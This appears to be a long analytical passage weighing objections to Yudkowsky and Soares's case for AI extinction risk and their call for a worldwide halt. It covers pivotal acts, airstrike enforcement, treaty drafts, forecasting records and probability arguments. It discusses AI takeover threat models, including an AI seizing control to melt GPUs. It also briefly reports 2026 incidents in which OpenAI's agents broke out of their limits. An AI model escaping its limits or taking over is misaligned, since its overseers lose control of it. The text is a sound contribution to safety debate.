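The verdict on Christiano's point about earlier AIs is generous to the book, since the story of Sable addresses only part of it. This section includes his 2023 objection and Transformer's from 2025 because they continue the earlier dispute.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grace: human power comes from shared knowledge, not individual intelligence | Answered in the text | The thesis covers only an AI that outperforms humanity as a whole |
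| Grace: people with AI tools may keep up with AI agents | Unanswered | No reply found |
| Grace: some tasks leave little room for improvement | Answered in the text | Chapter 1 argues that no practical ceiling stands in the way |
| Grace: the argument would also condemn corporations | Unanswered | No reply found, though a defender could point to several differences |
| Grace: few goals make a takeover worth the cost | Answered outside it | Soares argues that the Earth is worth taking if it yields more than it costs to collect |
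| Christiano: earlier AIs will have transformed the world first (2) | Answered in the text | Sable starts to win without decisive technology |
| Christiano: training selects against hidden abilities (3) | Unanswered | No reply found |
| Christiano: developers can train AIs to check one another (24) | Unanswered | No reply found on AIs trained as critics |
| Christiano: AI may master research before manipulation (25) | Unanswered | No reply found, though the evidence on persuasion from 2026 favours Yudkowsky |
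| Christiano (2023): an AI might care slightly about people | Answered outside it | Most ways of caring slightly would not give people a good future |
| Transformer: humans keep monkeys around | Answered outside it | Most horses that remain do so because people like them |

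## The demand for a worldwide halt

If a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, somebody has to make sure that nobody builds one. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought the way to do this was to build a powerful AI first and use it to stop everyone else. Christiano then argued that ordinary policy was more likely to work, though he did not think its chances were good. In March 2023 Yudkowsky asked governments to prevent superintelligence by treaty.

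### What a pivotal act has to achieve

The List of Lethalities describes a pivotal act as a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and says that carrying it out takes a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky supposes that if a laboratory built only a weak, harmless AI, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world six months later.

He considers whether an act might be weak enough to be safe and still work. An AI might, for example, improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would be nice but would not stop Facebook. Melting every GPU, the type of chip companies use to train AI, would stop it, but the AI would have to design microscopic machines and send them out into a complicated world to find the chips. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its operators keep it safe.

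A delay does not count as pivotal on the usual definition. Destroying every chip factory might set AI back ten years, but the world would not obviously be in a better position afterwards. One reader objected that ten years would matter a great deal to someone who expected AI to kill everyone within two, because alignment researchers would have five times as long. Another expected the nearest authority to arrest the people who melted the GPUs and take their AI, unless a major government was behind them.

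### Christiano's preference for ordinary policy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can make the world safer in several less dramatic ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if aligned AIs had already repaired most of the security flaws in the world's computers, a misaligned AI could take over fewer of them.

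Ten small measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove about 65 per cent of the original risk. But if that risk had been 10 per cent a year, 3.5 per cent a year would remain, and humanity would have only about an even chance of lasting twenty years. Christiano's approach therefore works only if people keep adding measures or the dangerous period ends. Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act because it would end that period.

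Christiano also objects that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require an AI laboratory to gain overwhelming force and then use it only for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond and how toxic the plan is.

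Christiano admits that restricting computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Preferring the laboratory's route would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify it.

But Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that "don't build powerful AI" is a hard policy to carry out. It requires countries to cooperate in a way they often haven't, even when the stakes were clear and they had much less to gain by cheating. He compares two unlikely successes without giving an estimate for either.

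### Why Yudkowsky turned to governments

Yudkowsky asks for an international treaty in the op-ed, as he and Soares do in the book, and neither text relies on a pivotal act. Yudkowsky has given his own explanation for this, though it looks like a concession to Christiano. In September 2021 he had dismissed the hope that countries would cooperate, writing that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem". He advised people who trusted in policy to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new, sometimes dangerous abilities. He thought such research would be much easier to stop than AI.

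A reader of the op-ed later collected these remarks to show how MIRI's strategy had changed. Yudkowsky replied that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would remove the danger, and that he was still not very optimistic about policy. "There is just nothing else left," he wrote. Two days after the op-ed appeared, he had already called the halt a last resort that he had spent twenty years trying to avoid needing.

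He also gives a more hopeful reason in TIME. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear about the risk of extinction, they say maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously.

Yudkowsky's explanations are therefore about his chances of success, and he never accepts in them that looking for a pivotal act was a mistake. He now agrees with Christiano that a treaty is more likely to work than an aligned AI that imposes its will on the world. But Christiano wanted many partial measures, and a worldwide halt is a single decisive one, carried out by governments instead of an AI. It also has the same target as Yudkowsky's 2022 example of a pivotal act, which was to burn all GPUs. In 2023 he asked governments to count GPUs and bomb any large collection that broke the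 rules.

The change is also smaller than it appears. In the List of Lethalities, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by powerful countries and companies would only delay disaster unless all progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He did not treat such a halt as a real option in 2022, but in the op-ed he called for a large part of it.

### The terms in TIME

The policy in the op-ed has these parts:

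- The ban on new large training runs is worldwide and has no end date. It makes no exceptions for governments or armed forces.
- Governments shut down all large clusters of GPUs.
- They set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it as training methods become more efficient.
- They track every GPU sold, and quickly make agreements with one another so that banned work does not move abroad.
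- If a country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster, the members fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and are willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike.
- They declare that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they will run some risk of one to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Yudkowsky would consider one exception to the halt, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet and not to the point where they talk or plan. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters. He adds that if the United States halts first, China has to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage.

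The ceiling has to fall because computing power is only a rough measure of what an AI can do. If better methods each year halved the computing needed for a given result, then after ten years a laboratory under a fixed ceiling could get results that would have taken about a thousand times as much computing at the start.

### "Thank you for the drama"

The day after the op-ed appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signers of the open letter wanted. She pointed to principles the administration had published in October 2022 and said a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked if she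 agreed that this did not sound good.

Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. Doocy said it sounded crazy, "but is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a comprehensive process and thanked him for the drama. The next questioner apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", an American detained in Russia. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that the broadcaster had also asked the National Security Council for comment and had received none after more than 24 hours.

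Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about how outsiders would react to the article, and one of them sent it to four friends who do not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to slow development drastically because experts believed it might. Another thought the article was overwrought but still wanted safeguards. The sample is very small, but these two reactions suggest that people can doubt Yudkowsky's argument and still support part of his policy.

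Another reader expected the proposal to fail and to make it harder to work with people who liked the idea of alignment but wanted to use AI. The reader grew more hopeful after noticing that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

Someone who works on AI objected to a different part of the op-ed, the claim that many people in the field privately expect a catastrophe and carry on. This commenter said that people build AI because they believe it will do great good. A forum member who often talks to staff at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind had met nobody there who put the chance of doom above 50 per cent, but many who put it between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Those estimates are far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they still describe a remarkable risk to take with everyone's lives. The forum member saw little moral difference between a 5 per cent chance and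 a 50 per cent chance.

### Treaty enforcement or an act of war

The airstrike proposal caused the most argument. One forum member thought a prominent figure's call for pre-emptive attacks, even on nuclear powers, was a reminder not to trust quick calculations that make extreme actions look worthwhile. A MIRI employee replied that the proposal was good, but that wanting a treaty "with teeth" did not excuse other drastic ideas.

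The critic answered that the strikes would not enforce a treaty, because they would fall on countries that had never signed it. Another participant compared the ban with the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that refused to join the convention and then openly built biological weapons might expect retaliation, possibly including force. Diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and if the major powers had already agreed to ban AI, smaller countries might simply give way.

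Supporters cited two Israeli airstrikes as precedents. In 1981 Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor at Osirak in Iraq, and in 2007 it destroyed a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Neither attack led to a full war. But a reader pointed out that in both cases a country with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

Yudkowsky added two notes to the article. On 30 March he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that writers should admit it, as he thought George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had. He objected to people who described a call for law and treaty as a call for violence, because lawful and unlawful force are different. One reader rejected this distinction, since a person shot by the police is just as dead, but liked Yudkowsky's directness.

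On 31 March Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that defied the halt with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted countries to announce in advance what they would fight over, because he blamed both world wars on their failure to do so. He argued that if Britain, the United States and China were going to bomb a Russian data centre, it would be very dangerous for Russia to think they were bluffing, even if the three countries were wrong about AI.

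That is a good argument for making the threat clearly, but it does not show that anyone should make it. Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that his alliance would be "extraordinary". He offered the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, saying that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A commenter replied that the strike was illegal under international law and that no treaty had authorised it. Countries that feared the spread of nuclear weapons never agreed to bomb anyone they suspected of building a reactor. Osirak is therefore a precedent for such an attack but not for its legality, which is a problem for Yudkowsky because he had defended his proposal the day before as lawful force.

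Whether a strike would be worth the danger depends on what it would prevent. One critic, who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, called the plan insane. The MIRI employee answered that even a 15 per cent risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. The critic then asked how likely a strike on a Chinese data centre was to start a nuclear war, and how much of the risk from AI it would remove.

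Some invented figures show why the second half of that question matters. Suppose a strike on a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, so that it loses 100 million lives on average. If the strike also removes a 5 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, it saves 400 million on average. But if somebody else would soon build a similar data centre, the strike might lower the risk by only half a percentage point and save 40 million on average. The case for bombing one data centre is therefore strongest when the halt is working nearly everywhere else.

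Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen. He wrote that he expected everyone to die, and that he had described what a coalition of nuclear powers could do if many people suddenly decided they wanted to live.

### Eight chips and a draft agreement

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would gather computing power into places where inspectors can monitor it, outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, as a last resort, allow action against rogue data centres. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier notes that the largest training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs.

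Better training methods could eventually make even a limit of eight chips too loose. A training run that takes 20,000 chips three months would take eight chips 625 years. But if better methods halved the computing needed every year, eight chips could do the same job in three months after a little over eleven years. At that rate, a limit on chips alone would not last for the 30 years that Yudkowsky thinks alignment could take, which helps explain why he and Soares want to outlaw the research as well. The research ban would be harder to enforce, because people can start work on a better algorithm without the building and large electricity supply that a data centre needs.

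Members of both houses of the US Congress asked Yudkowsky and Soares for specific proposals. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement, they reply that they are not policy experts. They write that some laws would be easier to pass but would serve mainly as stepping stones, and that they have much more to say about the harder laws that would address the core of the problem. They offer draft treaty language prepared by MIRI's technical governance team as an illustration, and expect that governments would spread its provisions over several treaties.

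Aaron Scher presented MIRI's plan in a talk in August 2025. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher uses past arms-control agreements as models, but acknowledges that it would be difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous AI work. The same chips can run existing models for customers or train new ones, so inspectors would need to know how the chips are being used as well as how many there are.

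On 18 November 2025 the team published a full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which runs to more than fifty pages. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and stops dangerous research. MIRI says people would keep access to current, safe uses of AI. The agreement would postpone superintelligence until there are proper safeguards, potentially for decades.

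The full version also discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 per cent. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods. Both positions are weaker than the claim in the book's title, so more people could support the agreement, including those who accept Christiano's view that the danger is serious but far from certain. But a lower estimate of the risk also makes the alternatives more attractive. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and that better safety research could reduce it to 1 per cent, has less reason to want a halt than someone who thinks nothing else can work.

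### What a halt would cost

Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think policies like the chip limit cannot be implemented and would "tank the global economy" if they were. The harm depends a good deal on which version governments adopt. Companies use large GPU clusters both to train new models and to run chatbots, so shutting down all the clusters, as the op-ed asks, would cut off many services people already use. The 2025 draft would keep current services and give up future ones. That loss would be much smaller, though it would include any medical discoveries that only a more capable AI could make soon.

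A reader of the op-ed tried to weigh such losses against the danger by comparing AI to air travel. If the benefit of a flight is 10, the harm of dying in a crash is 1,000, and the chance of surviving is *x*, the flight is worth taking when 10*x* is greater than 1,000(1 − *x*), which requires *x* to be above about 99 per cent. By the same calculation, the reader argued, people should agree with Yudkowsky unless they think the chance of extinction is below 1 per cent.

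But passengers who refuse to fly stay safely on the ground, whereas a halt only postpones the flight and may or may not make it safer. Suppose waiting several decades reduces the benefit by half, or 5 units. On the reader's scale, the halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. That is still a small reduction, but a halt that broke down after ten years might not achieve it, and one that left more countries racing to build AI could raise the risk.

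Another critic doubts that researchers would use a halt well. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study and relied mostly on theory and toy experiments, and MIRI has admitted that its work from that period largely failed. The critic also thinks that alignment research and research on more capable AI are almost inseparable, so a ban on one might stop the other. The first objection is weaker against a halt that began in 2026, because researchers could spend years studying existing models. The second is harder to answer, because someone would have to decide which alignment experiments fall under a ban on research that makes AI more capable.

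Tracking chips raises practical problems too. One reader of the op-ed suspected that people could turn old GPUs from gaming computers and cryptocurrency farms into training centres, and wondered whether manufacturers could cripple those GPUs with a software update. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could probably count new ones, but the millions already sold would be harder to track.

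### MacAskill and the eggs in one basket

In his review of the book, MacAskill objected that a worldwide halt was extremely unlikely to happen. He also thought it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, and more competitors would be in the race if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment. Finally, he thought the proposal distracts people from technical and political measures they could take now.

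A MIRI employee read this as a plan to press ahead and hope, and replied that MacAskill was relying on several debatable claims at once, including that alignment is fairly easy, that AI will advance gradually and that even the least careful companies will be competent. The employee argued that it would be hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that all of them were true, and that nobody would willingly put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The employee accused MacAskill of wanting humanity to rely on a single plan.

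MacAskill replied that the charge of relying on a single measure applied more to the book. He preferred an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a bit, including some to slow the most dangerous period, when AIs speed up AI research. He denied opposing government monitoring of computing power and said the option to slow down later would be extremely valuable. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 per cent. He had repeatedly changed his mind about whether speeding up AI now was good or bad, but leaned toward thinking it mildly good, partly because society would take notice earlier.

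MacAskill worries partly about how the message affects people. Some may decide that a decades-long ban will never happen and give up. Others may accept an intense concentration of AI development that makes it easier for a small group of humans to seize power. He described talking to someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. That person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea, and MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a big reason.

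One reader replied that MacAskill's easier wins would not keep anyone alive, because they would leave the risk of a takeover above 50 per cent. The dispute over policy is largely the same dispute over risk, since dividing effort among several measures makes good sense if MacAskill's estimate is right but doesn't help much if the reader's is.

The two sides are closer on what to do first. The MIRI employee later concluded that they probably agreed on most of what MIRI cares about, including extensive monitoring of computing power and the value of being able to slow down. A register of chips would help with both a halt and MacAskill's milder measures. His warning about competitors catching up applies mainly to a halt that covers only the leaders. Yudkowsky had asked for a worldwide ban with no exceptions partly to prevent such catching up, but a partial ban is much easier to get.

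### Pacing, pausing and brakes in 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building AI began calling for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

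Amodei's proposal would change how companies build more powerful AI, while Yudkowsky wants them to stop building it. The evaluators could find that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic and OpenAI's commitment does not by itself require anyone to abandon a training run.

Later that month, OpenAI went further and paused training and other work with its most capable models after a second incident in which its agents broke out of their limits. For a time this resembled a small part of what Yudkowsky had asked for. But OpenAI had imposed the pause only on itself, so its competitors had no duty to wait, and it planned to resume once it was confident in its new safeguards.

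On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also promised never to "stifle" AI. Three days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

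| Measure | Who it covers | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The op-ed (2023) | Every country, by force if necessary | All large training runs | Indefinitely |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large-scale training and dangerous research | Until there are proper safeguards, perhaps decades |
| Amodei's essay (2026) | AI companies, and later governments | Nothing automatically | No fixed period |
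| OpenAI's pause (2026) | One company | Most work with its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in its safeguards |
| The White House accord (2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing | Not applicable |

Officials in Washington took the subject far more seriously in September 2026 than in March 2023, when the press room laughed at it. This supports MIRI's belief that people would listen, but it is weaker support for the belief that they would act, since MIRI's draft depends on American leadership and the American president had refused even to slow down. Christiano's warning that coordination would be hard has held up well so far.

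### Verdicts on the halt

"Dropped" in this table means only that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on the claim. Yudkowsky has not said that Christiano was right about pivotal acts. Several of the objections date from after 2022 because Yudkowsky had not proposed the treaty before then.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: no single act has to be pivotal (5) | Dropped | They now ask for a treaty, though a halt is also a single decisive step |
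| Christiano: ordinary policy is more promising than overwhelming power (6) | Dropped | Yudkowsky now prefers policy, because he sees nothing else left |
| Christiano: countries often fail to cooperate on such problems (agreement 12) | Answered outside it | Yudkowsky's note of 31 March: a strong enough coalition could act without everyone's consent |
| Forum critics: bombing countries that never signed is not treaty enforcement | Answered outside it | Yudkowsky accepts that it would be extraordinary and cites Osirak |
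| Collier: the policy would wreck the economy | Answered outside it | MIRI's draft keeps current, safe uses of AI |
| MacAskill: a halt lets competitors catch up | Answered in the text | The ban is worldwide and has no exceptions |
| MacAskill: the book relies on one basket | Answered outside it | A MIRI employee argues that going ahead depends on too many debatable claims |

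## How certain the case is and how reviewers judged it

How much people should give up for a halt depends on how likely extinction is without one, and Yudkowsky thinks it is almost certain. On 1 April 2022, in what looked like an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and that survival was unattainable. He later told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus recounts both episodes in his Lawfare review and calls this confidence premature.

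In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99 per cent. According to his MIRI colleague Harms, Yudkowsky is against giving a number, partly because his estimates have been extremely unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would say about 99 per cent if someone built a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. Small differences between percentages this high are significant, because someone starting from the same place needs evidence about ten times as strong to reach 99.5 per cent (odds of 199 to 1) as to reach 95 per cent (19 to 1).

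### Arguments and track records

Christiano's main objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that Yudkowsky's assertions are "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He thinks Yudkowsky offers little new evidence, and mostly reasons from first principles or draws disputed conclusions from undisputed facts. Someone can still justify confidence in such conclusions by setting out arguments that others can check or by predicting events better than people who disagree.

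Christiano compares the first method to mathematics. Two mathematicians who have both proved many similar theorems may have excellent but opposite intuitions about a new one. They settle the matter by looking for a proof, not by comparing how sure they feel. He thinks Yudkowsky should be more interested in making arguments of this kind and answering objections to them. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could describe his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them.

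On the second method, Christiano mentions two failed predictions about how science works. Yudkowsky predicted that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. He also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, and that now looks wrong. Two examples chosen by a critic are a poor sample of Yudkowsky's record, but they matter here because he relies on his own sense of how research goes when he says that alignment researchers will not succeed in time.

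A third prediction is harder to score. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful AI by having it imitate human thought, because too much of that thought is hidden. Christiano found this plausible, but five years of progress in language models had led him to give roughly even odds that imitation would be competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He also pointed out that many methods lie between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the result. Developers have since combined imitation and reward, training models on human writing first and then rewarding them for results such as correct solutions, so neither man has clearly been right.

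Christiano objects more broadly that many of Yudkowsky's predictions cannot be proved wrong yet. Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate by reading one another's code, for example, but only at some later stage. Christiano says Yudkowsky often identifies something that will matter in the long run and then asserts, without argument, that it will matter soon. If the prediction doesn't come true, Yudkowsky can say that its stage hasn't arrived. Christiano thinks this makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess and leads Yudkowsky to overrate it in hindsight.

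### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano offered in 2022 to compare predictions and expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky or Soares accepted. Yudkowsky and Christiano had already compared forecasts in November 2021 on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had done it.

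Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had thought the Olympiad result likely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the chance that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this sort. It would take nearly eight such results in a row to move from even odds to 199 to 1. The Olympiad also tested how fast AI gains abilities, and an AI's mathematical skill is weak evidence of how hard it is to align. The result therefore weakens Christiano's claim to be the better forecaster but gives little support to near-certainty about extinction.

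### What MIRI's failures show

Harms defends the authors' confidence differently. He says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they spent many years looking hard for solutions and found none, and that a critic who has read only the book knows almost nothing about that experience.

Christiano questioned this kind of evidence in 2022. He argued that society had put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that people mostly did not yet know how hard alignment is, not that it is easy.

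Suppose someone begins with even odds that alignment is too hard for a full-sized research field to solve in time. If it is too hard, MIRI is certain to fail. If it isn't, a small nonprofit might still fail nine times out of ten, so MIRI's failure would raise the chance that the problem is too hard only from 50 to 53 per cent. If MIRI would instead solve a solvable problem nine times out of ten, its failure would raise the chance to 91 per cent. MIRI's failure is therefore strong evidence only to someone who thinks very highly of its researchers.

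Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is inconsistent about the unknown, because he readily accepts that a future AI might find a way round any safeguard, even if nobody can say how, but is much less willing to accept that future researchers might be as ingenious.

### An ice cube in hot water

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for such a forecast by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones in the book's introduction. Anybody can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will go. They call the book's thesis an "easy call" in this sense and treat the date when superintelligence will arrive as a hard one.

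It is easier to predict that an ice cube will melt, or that a player will lose to Stockfish, than to predict how. The prediction about ice is reliable because nearly every path ends in melting, and because people have watched a great deal of ice melt. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that nearly every way of building a superintelligence with present methods ends in extinction. The analogy illustrates that claim but gives no reason to believe it. The prediction about ice also holds only if nobody puts the glass in a freezer first, and much of the disagreement about AI is over what people will do beforehand.

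Harms also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares claim everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but don't claim that a reader should be more than 90 per cent sure of this after finishing the book. He thinks a non-expert who comes away as pessimistic as they are has made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone so certain. He even thinks it is fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident.

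Soares answers more practically that he finds it strange when people who put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent respond to the book by calling him overconfident, when they could be telling the world that everyone, including themselves, should stop. MacAskill disagreed with a similar argument from a MIRI employee, in an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He pointed out that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and that he knew of nobody who held that estimate and also believed that only a global moratorium could reduce the risk. Soares is right that a much lower estimate can still justify drastic action, but it cannot justify the title he and Yudkowsky chose for the book.

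### Five steps at 80 per cent

Critics often use numbers to make the complaint about confidence, multiplying probabilities as with Grace's three premises. If five steps are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 33 per cent.

But the steps may not be independent. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of the five steps toward disaster has a 95 per cent chance. If alignment is easy, each has a 35 per cent chance. The overall chance of each step is still 80 per cent, but the chance of all five is now 58 per cent, because each step that happens makes it more likely that alignment is hard and so that the next step will happen too. Once the first has happened, the second has an 88 per cent chance, and once the first four have happened, the fifth has about a 95 per cent chance. If the steps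 always happened or failed together, the chance of all five would be 80 per cent.

Yudkowsky named the mistake of overlooking this the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago. Harms explains that it has three parts. People don't raise their estimate for each stage enough after assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump roughly even odds at each, but a candidate who had cleared three would have been likely to clear the fourth.

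The same method can make survival look unlikely. To survive, people might need to find a way to align superintelligence in time, get every leading company to use it, keep thieves from stealing the models, stop reckless newcomers, and have the alignment technique still work on much more powerful systems. At 80 per cent each, the result is again 33 per cent, but now for survival instead of extinction. Harms divides survival into years instead. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, it has a 63 per cent chance of dying out within the century.

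Fewer things should have to go right for humanity to survive if, as Christiano argues, only one approach to alignment has to work. Most of the reasons for optimism he lists are not part of his main plan. He thinks there are more ways for hopes to come true than for dangers to, because people who want to solve alignment already exist, whereas an AI that wants to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed to solve much of the problem. In his research, he assumes that almost everything goes wrong, but he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from worlds where the problem is easier.

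Many routes to safety help less if they could all fail together. Alexander considers the long chain of assumptions one of the few reasonable objections to the case for danger. But he finds it hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5 to 10 per cent.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6 per cent

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave his own estimate in a review of the book. He listed five ways humanity might avoid disaster and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

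| What might prevent disaster | His estimate | Harms's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | This includes a global ban, which MIRI is asking for |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | Training teaches an AI to please people, not to be good |
| Researchers find better methods | 70% | Some of the evidence has already counted in the previous row |
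| AI does something alarming and people ban it | 60% | Five separate things have to go right |
| AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | An AI that has got this far can find money, allies and laboratories |

Disaster requires all five to fail, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog considers this an outrageous risk, greater than the risk of dying in a car accident, and urges readers to work on alignment. He gives a further chance of about 8 per cent that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as through human misuse.

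Harms welcomes that attitude but thinks the calculation commits all three parts of the fallacy. His clearest example is the third row, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Several of the reasons for optimism there are themselves forms of ordinary training, such as using rewards to direct an AI's drives. He would merge the second and third rows into a single 91 per cent chance that some method works, which leaves the total unchanged but makes the optimism easier to see.

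Harms also divides the fourth row into five steps: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is again about one in three, not 60 per cent. Harms has just criticised this method, and he half admits to using it himself when he quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic back at him. But the example does show how easily the answer changes with the number of steps.

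Bentham's Bulldog expected a ban partly because countries shut down nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident. Harms replied that they did not close every plant, and that reactors are still being built. He thinks that if AI were used in a biological attack, governments might close civilian projects and then race one another to build superintelligence. When Harms asked what sort of event would be enough to bring about a ban, Bentham's Bulldog suggested the first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was less serious than either. It led one company to pause part of its training, but no country imposed a ban.

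These objections could raise Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk from 2.6 to about 9 per cent. If the failure of ordinary training is a sign that alignment is hard, the chance that better methods work might fall from 70 to 40 per cent, and the chance of a successful ban from 60 to 30 per cent. But even if every later safeguard were worthless, the risk could not exceed 27 per cent, because he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training is enough. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore comes from that estimate, not from the way he multiplies the probabilities.

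Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare an AI's answers and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the AI to give answers the second model scores highly. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to feeding a rat for some behaviors and shocking it for others, and points out that existing AIs are mostly friendly. Harms thinks they look friendly only because they are too weak to do much harm. He argues that if slaveholders had used RLHF, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery. A reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant "RLHF" to stand for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that much of his reply on this point might then fail, and he considers this the part of the dispute they are least likely to settle.

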